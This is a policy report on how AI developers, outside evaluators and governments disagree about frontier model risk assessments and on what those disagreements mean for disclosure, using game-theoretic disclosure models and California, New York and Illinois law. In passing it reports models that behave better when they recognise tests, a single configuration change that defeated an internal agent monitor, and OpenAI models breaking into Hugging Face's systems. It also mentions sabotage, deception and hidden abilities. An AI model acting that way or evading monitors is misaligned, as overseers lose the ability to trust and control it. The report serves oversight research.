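# Disclosing Conflicting Risk Analyses in AI Safety Assessment

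## Who assesses the risks of AI models, and how their findings conflict

AI risk assessment means testing an AI model and the safety measures around it to judge how likely the model is to cause serious harm. These harms include help with biological or chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and sabotage by a model acting against its developer's intentions. Most of what the public knows about these risks comes from the companies that build the most capable models. Outside organisations and government institutes now examine the same models, and they do not always agree with the companies' conclusions.

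When assessors disagree, someone has to decide whether to tell the public, and in what form. This decision is likely to come up more often as the number of assessors grows. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary document pledging to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

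### The three kinds of assessor

The developer, the company that trains the model, assesses it first. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, describes how internal teams assess what the model can do and then assess the measures meant to keep its abilities from causing harm. These teams can in principle see everything, including the training process, unreleased models, and how the company's own staff use them. The company pays for this work and also earns money from releasing the model.

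A risk assessment published under a developer's name states the position of its leadership. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, manages catastrophic risks under a voluntary framework, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under this policy, subject experts draft the assessment, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and a designated officer make the final determination. These two then send the board the report and the colleagues' feedback, but the policy does not list that feedback among the report's required contents.

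Developers also differ in how well they assess risks. Seven experts graded nine developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The risk assessment grade covers both a company's own tests and its use of outside testers. No developer earned more than a C+ on it, and Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Outside evaluators are separate from both the developer and the government, and many are nonprofits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), for example, studies how capable AI systems are and how they might escape human control, and SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. The case for involving them is that a company should not be the only judge of its own product. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the request of California's governor, includes third-party evaluation among the main tools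 of a "trust but verify" approach.

Outside evaluators depend on developers for access, which varies widely. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, and that SecureBio received four. Independent evaluations often need 20 business days or more, according to AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted voluntarily. By contrast, METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, where it interviewed staff and had data on training, computing power and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment to fit the time it had. An evaluator cannot contradict a developer on questions it had no time to examine, so the absence of a published conflict may mean only that no one outside the developer examined the question.

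Evaluators also differ in how they are funded. Donations fund METR, which charges no fee for its evaluations, but developers give it access to models and let it use them for free, as Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR has disclosed that these benefits give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. The consulting firm Accenture supplies Anthropic with embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. A different part of Anthropic already has a business relationship with Accenture to promote the use of its AI tools. Neither arrangement proves that a finding is biased, but readers need to know about both when they weigh an evaluator's agreement with a developer.

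Some outside evaluators publish full reports on their own websites. When they do not, readers depend on what the developer chooses to include in its own documents, and evaluators told NPR that no standard governs that choice.

Government evaluators are state bodies that test AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formed in November 2024, has ten members that cooperate on methods, including the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya (*NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, 2026). Government evaluators are publicly funded, so they do not depend on developers' fees, but their governments may have industrial or security interests. The evaluators get access to models through legal powers or agreements with developers,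 and they may know of threats that a company does not.

It is less clear what evaluators should publish. A summary of a discussion among evaluators, published on the UK AI Security Institute's site, left the question open because disclosing methods can help others reproduce a dangerous capability. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes a minimum: the purpose of the measurement, the method, the model and its settings, the limits on interpretation, and any conflicts of interest. The list omits disagreements with other assessors, so an evaluator could comply with it in full without telling readers that the developer had reached the opposite conclusion.

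The three groups sometimes overlap. METR, for instance, is a partner of AISI and gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office. When an outside evaluator and a government evaluator agree, they may therefore have relied on the same evidence.

### The documents they publish

A system card is a document that a developer publishes when it releases a model. It describes the model's test results and safety measures, but may include little detail about how the testers obtained those results.

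A risk report is a document in which a developer argues how large the risks from its models are and why it accepts them. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, rather than with each release, and its policy sets out the contents. In the report, the company describes the threats it considered, the evidence on each model's abilities and behaviour, and the measures in place. It then assesses the remaining risk from each threat and overall, and explains whether the benefits justify it. Another assessor can dispute any step of this reasoning, whereas a bare test score is hard to dispute without repeating the test.

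An external review is an outside body's written assessment of a developer's risk report. Anthropic, which describes the practice as an experiment, asks reviewers to say whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, which key claims they disagree with and why, and what would reduce the risk further. Of the three documents, only this one has a set place for disagreement. Anthropic commits to a full review at least when a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge the conclusion themselves. It will also arrange a review of all or part of a report, public or private, if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from the board, requests one.

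An external review starts from the developer's argument. Outside evaluators also develop their own arguments from their own questions, and these can cover risks that the developer never raised. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Despite its title, it is not a risk report in the sense just given, because it is an outside assessment.

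### Five kinds of conflict

Two assessors can differ at any point between running a test and drawing a conclusion. The examples below are invented.

| What the assessors differ on | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | A developer finds that its model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and an outside evaluator who allows more attempts finds 55%. | A new test under agreed conditions |
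| Interpretation | Both read a transcript in which a model deletes a log file; the developer sees an attempt to free disk space, the evaluator an attempt to hide a mistake. | A test for which the two readings predict different results |
| Scenarios | A developer analyses the theft of its model by outside hackers, and a government evaluator also analyses theft by an employee. | Analysis of the missing scenario, or a stated reason for leaving it out |
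| Threshold | Both find that a model helps students with one step in making a pathogen, but they differ on whether this is the "significant help" at which the developer promised stronger safeguards. | A more exact definition of the threshold |
| Sufficiency of the evidence | Both believe that a model is unlikely to sabotage research, but the evaluator does not think that three weeks of monitoring records are enough to show it. | Agreement on how much evidence the conclusion needs |

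A scenario here is a description of how a model's capability or behaviour could lead to harm. A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer has said it will take further measures.

Conflicts over measurement are the easiest to resolve, and some only look like conflicts when the headline figures are read alone. In the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic put the acceleration of its AI progress at 1.7 times, while METR's November 2026 estimate was about 2 times. According to Infobae, METR explained that its figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. METR's uncertainty range, 1.3 to 3 times, also includes Anthropic's figure.

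Interpreting the results is harder, because test conditions differ from real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is difficult to make sure results are informative beyond the test settings. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and behave better during them. Assessors who take that worry seriously will treat a clean result as weak evidence, while others will find it reassuring. Repeating the test need not resolve their disagreement, because each side can interpret the same result as before.

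Readers may never learn of a conflict over which scenarios to assess. They can compare two different scores, but if one assessor left a scenario out, there is no score from that assessor to compare. Readers can notice the omission only if someone has recorded which scenarios each assessor considered.

Whether a developer has crossed a risk threshold can depend on how the threshold is worded, and the developer usually writes it. One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for the rate of progress to double, with automation plausibly a substantial cause. The company measures the doubling against both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to the research. METR's estimate of about 2 times is almost exactly at the threshold, but its range extends well above and below it, and METR cautioned that progress in the comparison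 years may have been unusually slow. Careful readers could accept all of these figures and still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

When assessors disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient, more testing may not settle it. METR raised this general kind of objection in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), where it judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Further tests by the developer may eventually satisfy the reviewer, but they cannot establish how much evidence is enough. That depends on a standard of proof, and the field has not agreed on one. Anthropic concedes in its policy that parties may have very different views of good risk assessment.

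Leaving such a conflict unpublished can do harm even though both sides accept the conclusion. A reviewer who accepts the conclusion but finds the evidence thin is also warning about the next model. If the developer reuses the argument for a more capable system, the conclusion may no longer hold, and readers who never heard of the objection will have no reason to look at the argument again.

Real disputes tend to mix these kinds. An evaluator may measure a higher capability, suspect that the true figure is higher still, and therefore place the model over a threshold. Separating these parts before writing them up helps readers decide how to respond to each. They can reasonably wait for a better test if the measurement is disputed, but more testing may not settle a dispute over the standard of proof, so they have to judge which side is asking for the right amount of evidence.

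### What a body can withhold

A developer or evaluator that decides against full publication can withhold the finding, the evidence behind it, or the fact that someone disagreed. It can publish any one of these without the others, though people often discuss them as a single choice between openness and secrecy.

In its 2026 work at Anthropic, METR found that progress had roughly doubled in speed. It published this finding, but Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. According to Infobae, METR acknowledged that the public must therefore trust its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make the work harder to check. He defended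 them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Chan and Huamani reported that METR's team had some internal disagreements and uncertainty about the estimate.

The reasons for secrecy do not apply equally to evidence, findings and disagreements. Evidence may include trade secrets or instructions that would help an attacker, so a body can have good grounds for removing it. A finding is usually less sensitive, although news that a model has a particular dangerous ability may attract people who want to use it. In most cases, saying only that an evaluator disagreed with the developer about a threshold reveals very little sensitive information, but it does tell readers that the published conclusion is contested. A body that withholds a disagreement on grounds of security or confidentiality should therefore be able to say what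 a rival or an attacker would learn from the fact of the disagreement alone.

Anyone producing a disclosure generally starts by deciding whether to publish the conflict, though the law may already determine part of that decision. Much of what can be published later depends on the publication rights that the developer and evaluator agree on before testing starts, and on whether they keep records of the scenarios they dropped and the colleagues who dissented. The next steps are to write up what remains in dispute and then decide what to redact. Government evaluators face the same tasks under their own constraints. Researchers have begun to run experiments on how these choices affect public trust.

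## Whether to publish conflicting findings

Evaluators usually show a developer their findings before publishing anything. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR did this in its assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI. The developer can then correct factual errors, and the evaluator can drop a point or keep it. The decision about whether to publish mainly concerns the points on which they still disagree.

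### The case for publishing

The most direct reason to publish is that outsiders can find mistakes the two parties missed or could not agree on. Private review also catches many errors. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. METR found that changing a single configuration setting caused these systems to misclassify an agent's activity, making anyone much less likely to monitor that activity. A developer can fix a flaw like this without telling the public. But if the developer does not accept that there is a flaw, private review leaves the decision to the developer. Publication lets other researchers examine both sides' reasoning and puts pressure on the developer to respond. It also lets other companies with similar systems check for the same weakness.

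Some researchers want to make this kind of outside checking compulsory. An earlier proposal would require developers to disclose key audit findings for peer review. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks, extends that proposal to changes in the standards that auditors apply. Without this disclosure, if a developer quietly rewords a threshold after an evaluator concludes that a model has crossed it, readers may see no conflict.

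Publication also shows decision-makers the real range of expert judgement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus and attributes it to the speed of technological change. In such a field, a single estimate can look more certain than it is. For example, a government agency might have a policy of restricting any model that can complete more than 40% of a set of hacking tasks. If the agency saw only the developer's figure of 20%, it would not restrict the model. If it also saw an evaluator's figure of 55%, it would have a reason to pay for another test before deciding. The agency needs the evaluator's figure even if the developer later turns out to be right, because it cannot know that in advance.

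Developers also gain from publishing unfavourable findings, because readers then have more reason to believe the favourable ones. If a developer hires three evaluators to review a dangerous model, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly calling it safe, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. One favourable review is therefore weak evidence if the developer publishes only the reviews it likes, and readers who do not know how many it commissioned cannot tell how weak. This practice is known as ratings shopping in the credit rating industry. Charnock and colleagues raise a related concern that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good news. A developer that promises in advance to publish every review gives readers less reason to suspect this kind of selection.

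### Objections and replies

Publication can help attackers. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a paper on how to release AI models responsibly, describes earlier research on this in computer security. When a software flaw is disclosed, an update protects only the users who install it, while the disclosure helps attackers work out how the flaw operates. *The Oracle's Gambit* also argues that AI is removing the head start that well-timed disclosure once gave defenders. Some findings expose risks that have no fix. For example, a description of how a model helped with a step in making a pathogen may remain useful to an attacker for years.

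Evaluators can meet much of this objection by withholding details until the developer has fixed the flaw, and by leaving out methods that would still be dangerous after the fix. Knowing only that a disagreement exists rarely helps an attacker, but a statement that an evaluator doubts the monitoring of one particular tool would show an attacker where to look. The evaluator could instead say that the dispute is about how much activity the monitoring covers. The objection still applies to technical details, and it may justify describing a dispute in general terms until the flaw is fixed.

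Developers also worry about helping rivals, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for redacting METR's evidence. Accounting researchers call this kind of information "proprietary." *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) defines proprietary information as any information whose disclosure could change a firm's future earnings. That includes a training method that competitors could copy, but also a finding that a safeguard fails, if customers would leave when they heard about it. Keeping the method secret protects the company's investment in research, while keeping the finding secret protects sales that depend on customers not knowing the facts. A developer that calls a disagreement commercially sensitive should therefore say whether it fears imitation or lost sales. Fear of imitation is a good reason to withhold technical know-how, but evaluators can usually report a disagreement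 without including it.

People may write less frankly if they expect others to publish what they write. An engineer might leave a worrying guess out of a first draft that could become public, even though colleagues need to hear it. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators cannot see. But they note that staff may also tell on-site evaluators about concerns they have not raised with management, so the overall effect on candour is unclear. Organisations can reduce the risk by publishing their final positions and reasons while keeping drafts and individual names private. This largely resolves the problem when two organisations disagree, but is less effective when a developer's own employees disagree, because readers may be able to guess who dissented.

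The objection about voluntary access is harder to answer. As long as outside assessment is voluntary, a developer can respond to an embarrassing report by refusing the next assessment. Refusing also spares it the reputational and legal risks of admitting evaluators. Reporting its risks could also make a company more likely to be sued, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on how much they disclose. If companies withdraw, the public loses both the reports and the fixes developers make when evaluators raise problems in private.

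Recent experience suggests that publication does not always drive developers away. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report* and let it publish without their approval. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research investigate on site and publish a report, though it kept the right to redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. These developers all agreed to take part, so these examples cannot show how many others would refuse.

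In return for access, evaluators can offer developers some protection, such as time to check facts before publication and a published response beside the finding. The only drawback for readers is a short delay. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings while the evaluator still disclosed the purpose and dates of its work. This might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but the company would have most reason to use the clause when the findings were bad. Keeping a report private also doesn't remove the legal risk. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report written by its security consultant.

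The access objection therefore still applies as a limit on what evaluators can demand while assessment is voluntary. It would be much weaker if the law required assessments or if every major developer accepted the same terms, because refusing would no longer give a company an advantage over its rivals.

Interested parties may also exploit published disagreement. A company lobbying against a safety rule could cite any dispute between assessors as proof that the science is too uncertain to act on, and a campaigner could quote only the most alarming estimate. Withholding the dispute offers poor protection, because it may leak and then look like a cover-up. It is better to publish what the assessors agree on next to what they dispute. In the hacking example, the developer and the evaluator might both think the model needs stronger safeguards whichever figure is right. If the report includes this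 shared conclusion, a lobbyist will find it harder to use the dispute as an argument for doing nothing. Assessors still cannot control how others quote them, and only experiments on audiences can show how much harm this does.

A report could also give a fringe view the same standing as a well-supported one. Readers told only that "experts disagree" may imagine an even split when nine assessors hold one view and one holds another. In a settled science, a publisher could defer to the consensus, but Ziosi and colleagues find little stable consensus in AI risk assessment, which makes this harder. A developer could also dismiss any critic as fringe.

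The publisher could instead include a dissenting view, however few assessors hold it, if the assessor examined the relevant evidence, gave reasons specific enough for others to answer, and kept the view after hearing the reply. The report can then state how many assessors hold each view and give more space to the better-supported one. Under these conditions, the objection still affects how the publisher presents a disagreement, but it isn't a good reason to hide one.

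None of the six objections justifies routinely concealing that disagreements exist. The most serious is the loss of voluntary access, and how much it matters depends partly on whether developers have their own reasons to publish bad news.

### Why a developer might publish bad news voluntarily

*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) reviews economic research on when sellers reveal unfavourable facts about their products without a legal duty to do so. The research deals with evidence that buyers can verify, which a seller can withhold but not falsify.

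*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that sellers sometimes reveal everything they know. We can apply the same argument to AI by assuming that each model has a safety score between 0 and 1, that higher scores mean safer models, and that every score is equally likely. Each developer knows its own model's score, and readers know this. Each developer wants readers to estimate its score as high as possible, and publishing is free.

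If every developer stayed silent, readers would estimate each score at the average, 0.5. Every developer with a score above 0.5 would then do better by publishing. Readers would conclude that the remaining silent developers score below 0.5 and lower their estimate to 0.25. Developers between 0.25 and 0.5 would now gain by publishing, which would push the estimate down to 0.125. This continues until only a developer with the lowest possible score has nothing to gain by publishing. Developers can work through this reasoning in advance and publish at once.

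Economists call this process unravelling. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) explains that it happens because any group that stays silent has at least one member that is better than the group's average and will prefer to reveal itself.

Unravelling requires readers to know that the developer has evidence. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits Dye with showing that when they do not, a firm with bad news can stay silent and pass for one that has nothing to report.

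### How much bad news can stay hidden

A small change to the example shows how much a developer can hide. Each developer now has evidence of its score with probability q. A developer without evidence has nothing to publish and cannot prove that it has nothing. A developer with evidence publishes if its score is above a cut-off, t, and otherwise stays silent.

Silent developers then fall into two groups:

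- Developers without evidence make up a share 1 − q of all developers, and their average score is 1/2.
- Developers hiding a low score make up a share qt, because a fraction t of all scores fall below t. Their average score is t/2.

Readers cannot tell the groups apart, so their estimate for a silent developer is the average over both. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, give the general formula, which in this example becomes:

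estimate after silence = [(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

A developer whose score is exactly t gains nothing by choosing one option over the other. Publishing gives it an estimate of t, so silence must also give it an estimate of t. Setting the formula equal to t and multiplying both sides by the denominator gives:

(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2 = (1 − q)t + qt²

Doubling both sides and collecting the terms produces a quadratic equation:

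qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0

Its positive solution is:

t = [√(1 − q) − (1 − q)] / q = √(1 − q) / [1 + √(1 − q)]

For q = 0.5, the square root of 0.5 is about 0.707, so t is 0.707/1.707, or about 0.41. For q = 0.9, the square root of 0.1 is about 0.316, so t is 0.316/1.316, or about 0.24. The table also includes a case in which almost every developer has evidence.

| Probability that a developer holds evidence (q) | Cut-off below which it stays silent (t) | Share of all developers that stay silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding evidence |
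|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

A developer with a score of 0.35 stays silent when q, the probability that a developer holds evidence, is 0.5, because readers then estimate its score at 0.41. When q is 0.9, readers would estimate a silent developer's score at only 0.24, so the same developer publishes. Kartik and colleagues prove more generally that a sender discloses more when it is more likely to hold evidence.

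More testing alone may not reduce concealment. Developers hide 41% of the evidence they hold when q is 0.5 and 24% when q is 0.9, but they hold much more evidence in the second case. The share of all developers hiding a bad result is therefore about the same, at 21% and 22%.

Announcing each assessment before it starts works better, because readers learn which developers are likely to hold evidence. Suppose developers commission assessments of 50 of 100 models, and 45 produce a usable result. If readers do not know which models are under assessment, q is 0.45, the cut-off is about 0.43, and developers hide about 19 of the 45 results. If developers announce all 50 assessments in advance, q rises to 0.9 for those models, the cut-off falls to 0.24, and developers hide about 11.

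The developer has to announce each assessment before it knows the result, because otherwise it could announce only the ones that went well. When an outside evaluator is involved, a short notice could state the evaluator, the model, and the purpose and dates of the work. If the developer later publishes only its own favourable analysis, readers will know to ask what the evaluator found.

### Which assumptions fail for AI developers

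In practice, readers often do not know whether a developer has evidence. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported in 2025 that only 4 of 13 companies both evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. When one of the other companies publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it disliked its test results or never ran the tests. Announcing assessments in advance addresses this problem, but the remaining assumptions can fail even when everyone knows that an assessment took place.

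Publishing also has costs, including legal exposure and the loss of trade secrets. In the example, suppose that every developer holds evidence and that publishing costs the equivalent of 0.1 on the safety scale. Silent developers have an average score of t/2, and a developer at the cut-off receives t − 0.1 if it publishes. Setting these equal gives t = 0.2, so the worst fifth of results stay hidden even though readers know they exist. Costs also vary between developers, and outsiders cannot observe them. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that Dye's model is a special case of this uncertainty, in which the cost is either zero or so high that disclosure is impossible. A developer with an embarrassing result can therefore claim to be protecting a trade secret, and readers may have no way to check. Disclosing that a disagreement exists, without publishing the technical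 evidence, reduces the cost and makes this excuse less plausible.

Readers may not be suspicious enough when findings go unpublished. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which senders withheld unfavourable information and many receivers were not sceptical enough of the omission unless they received repeated feedback. Charnock and colleagues similarly warn that saying a review took place without giving its findings could create a false sense of security. An announcement should therefore give a date by which the findings will be published, so that a missing report is easy to notice.

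In the example, readers also adjust their estimate to every small change in what they know, but many real decisions are a simple yes or no. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) discusses how unravelling can fail when readers have only a few options. A customer might, for instance, buy any model with an estimated safety score of at least 0.4. If every developer stays silent, the customer estimates each score at 0.5 and buys. Even the safest developer then has no reason to publish, and the least safe one sells its model because the customer assumes it is average. A similar problem could arise if a government only decides whether to allow a release.

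Developers can also run more than one test, or avoid testing. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who publicly commits to one experiment and can then privately run others and choose which results to reveal. An AI developer could announce one assessment, dislike the result, and publish a more favourable private test beside it. Readers would need to know about all the relevant tests to judge the conflict between the two results. If announcements make bad results too hard to hide, a developer may commission fewer assessments, which is another form of the access problem.

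Readers cannot always verify what a developer publishes. Of the 13 companies in the 2025 index, only IBM released a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce. Readers have less reason to believe a favourable score they cannot check, so a developer with a good result gains less by publishing it. Readers can then infer less from another developer's silence.

Finally, the example has only one source of information about each model, while in practice an outside evaluator may also publish. Kartik and colleagues show that the effect of an additional source depends on whether publishing or concealing a result is the greater burden. If publishing is the greater burden, a developer whose result is better than readers assume may stay silent and let the evaluator's report raise their estimate. The developer then discloses less, and readers can end up worse off than with one source. If concealing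 is the greater burden, a developer whose result is worse than readers assume expects the evaluator's report to lower their estimate anyway, so it gains less by hiding the result and discloses more.

Concealment is riskier when auditors or whistleblowers may expose it and regulators can punish it. In January 2015, for instance, the US road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. Adding evaluators is therefore more likely to reveal a developer's bad news if the developer also faces a penalty for hiding it.

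## What the law requires developers to disclose

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on what developers must disclose about catastrophic risks from their most capable models. The European Union also regulates such models, and its voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Parts of each law and of the Code affect whether a disagreement between assessors becomes public, though none of them deals directly with such disagreements.

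| Instrument | Publishing a risk assessment | Outside evaluators | Redactions | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Summary of assessments and results with each new model | Developer states the extent of their involvement | Developer describes and justifies them | No duty |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | Developer justifies them and keeps records | No duty |
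| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | As in California, in machine-readable form | As in California, plus a published audit report | As in California | Auditor describes material breaches of the law's requirements |
| EU Code of Practice | Full report to the regulator, public summary where necessary | Regulator receives their available reports | Developer may remove sensitive material from the summary | No separate duty |

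### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Most of its disclosure duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The rules do not cover a dispute about whether a chatbot gives bad financial advice.

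Each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that sets out its thresholds and how it assesses and reduces risk. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of the system card. This report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved."

A developer can describe the extent of an evaluator's involvement without giving its findings, for example by writing only that an outside evaluator tested the model for ten days. The law can also be read more strictly. It requires the results of all catastrophic risk assessments conducted under the framework, and the framework has to cover the use of third parties to assess risk. If an outside evaluation counts as one of these assessments, the developer must summarise its results too. The text does not settle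 which reading is correct, but the developer writes the summary under either one.

Developers may redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original information for five years. These duties apply only to information that a developer removes from a document, so a developer that writes a summary without mentioning an evaluator's objection does not have to justify the omission.

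The law bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, which gives readers some protection against this kind of omission. A developer would probably break this rule if it wrote that outside testing had confirmed its conclusion when the evaluator had rejected that conclusion. It would be harder to challenge a developer that stated its own conclusion and omitted the evaluator's, because the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

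The public sees less about models that a company uses internally. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the law does not require them to include an outside evaluator's view.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for providing no systematic way to check compliance. The advocacy group expected enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

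### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation and the company's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its framework. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached this threshold. The Midas Project said that the "High" rating also required OpenAI to add safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have done so.

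OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded the wording was ambiguous. It had written in the model's safety report that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said its tests had not shown this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex and that internal experts had confirmed the result.

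Critics disputed both the reading and the evidence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked the relevant autonomy, because a less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI has said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests.

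The dispute was therefore about both a threshold and whether the evidence was sufficient. OpenAI also handled two similar uncertainties differently. It assumed high cyber capability without definitive evidence but did not assume long-range autonomy, for which its evidence was also indirect. There may be good reasons for this difference, but SB 53 does not require a developer to explain such a choice.

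Ambiguous wording may be a better defence to a charge of making false statements about compliance than to a charge of failing to follow the framework, because the law's good-faith exemption covers the first but not the second. A court could therefore find that OpenAI broke the law even though it honestly believed it had complied.

SB 53 also requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI presented its statement as a clarification of the existing text. If that is right, the 30-day rule does not apply, even though the clarification determined which safeguards the model needed. A rule against quiet changes to thresholds would also need to cover such clarifications.

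The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and the complaint had not yet produced a public ruling. SB 53 does not require the office to answer a complaint or explain why it has not sued. If no case follows, outsiders cannot tell whether the state accepted OpenAI's reading, lacked evidence, or never examined the question.

### New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audits

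New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical. In New York, as in California, it will therefore be unclear whether a developer that reports an evaluator's involvement must also report what the evaluator found.

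The main difference for outsiders is who enforces the law. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will share enforcement with the state's Attorney General, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A group with a complaint like the Midas Project's could then take it to a specialised regulator.

Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

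Auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may require them to read documents on its premises and may restrict their note-taking. Their report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a high-level summary and a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions" within 30 days of receiving it.

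The auditor checks compliance and does not have to judge whether the developer has estimated its risks correctly. But the law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so the auditor has to interpret those frameworks. If such an audit had covered GPT-5.3-Codex, the auditor would have had to consider whether OpenAI's framework required the disputed safeguards. If the auditor had agreed with the Midas Project and considered the breach material, OpenAI would have had to publish that conclusion, subject to redaction.

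The developer makes those redactions. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General receive the redacted report, and their right to request access is subject to the same redactions. The auditor can therefore read material that the law does not entitle the state to see in the report. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, private groups cannot sue under the Act.

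### The EU Code of Practice

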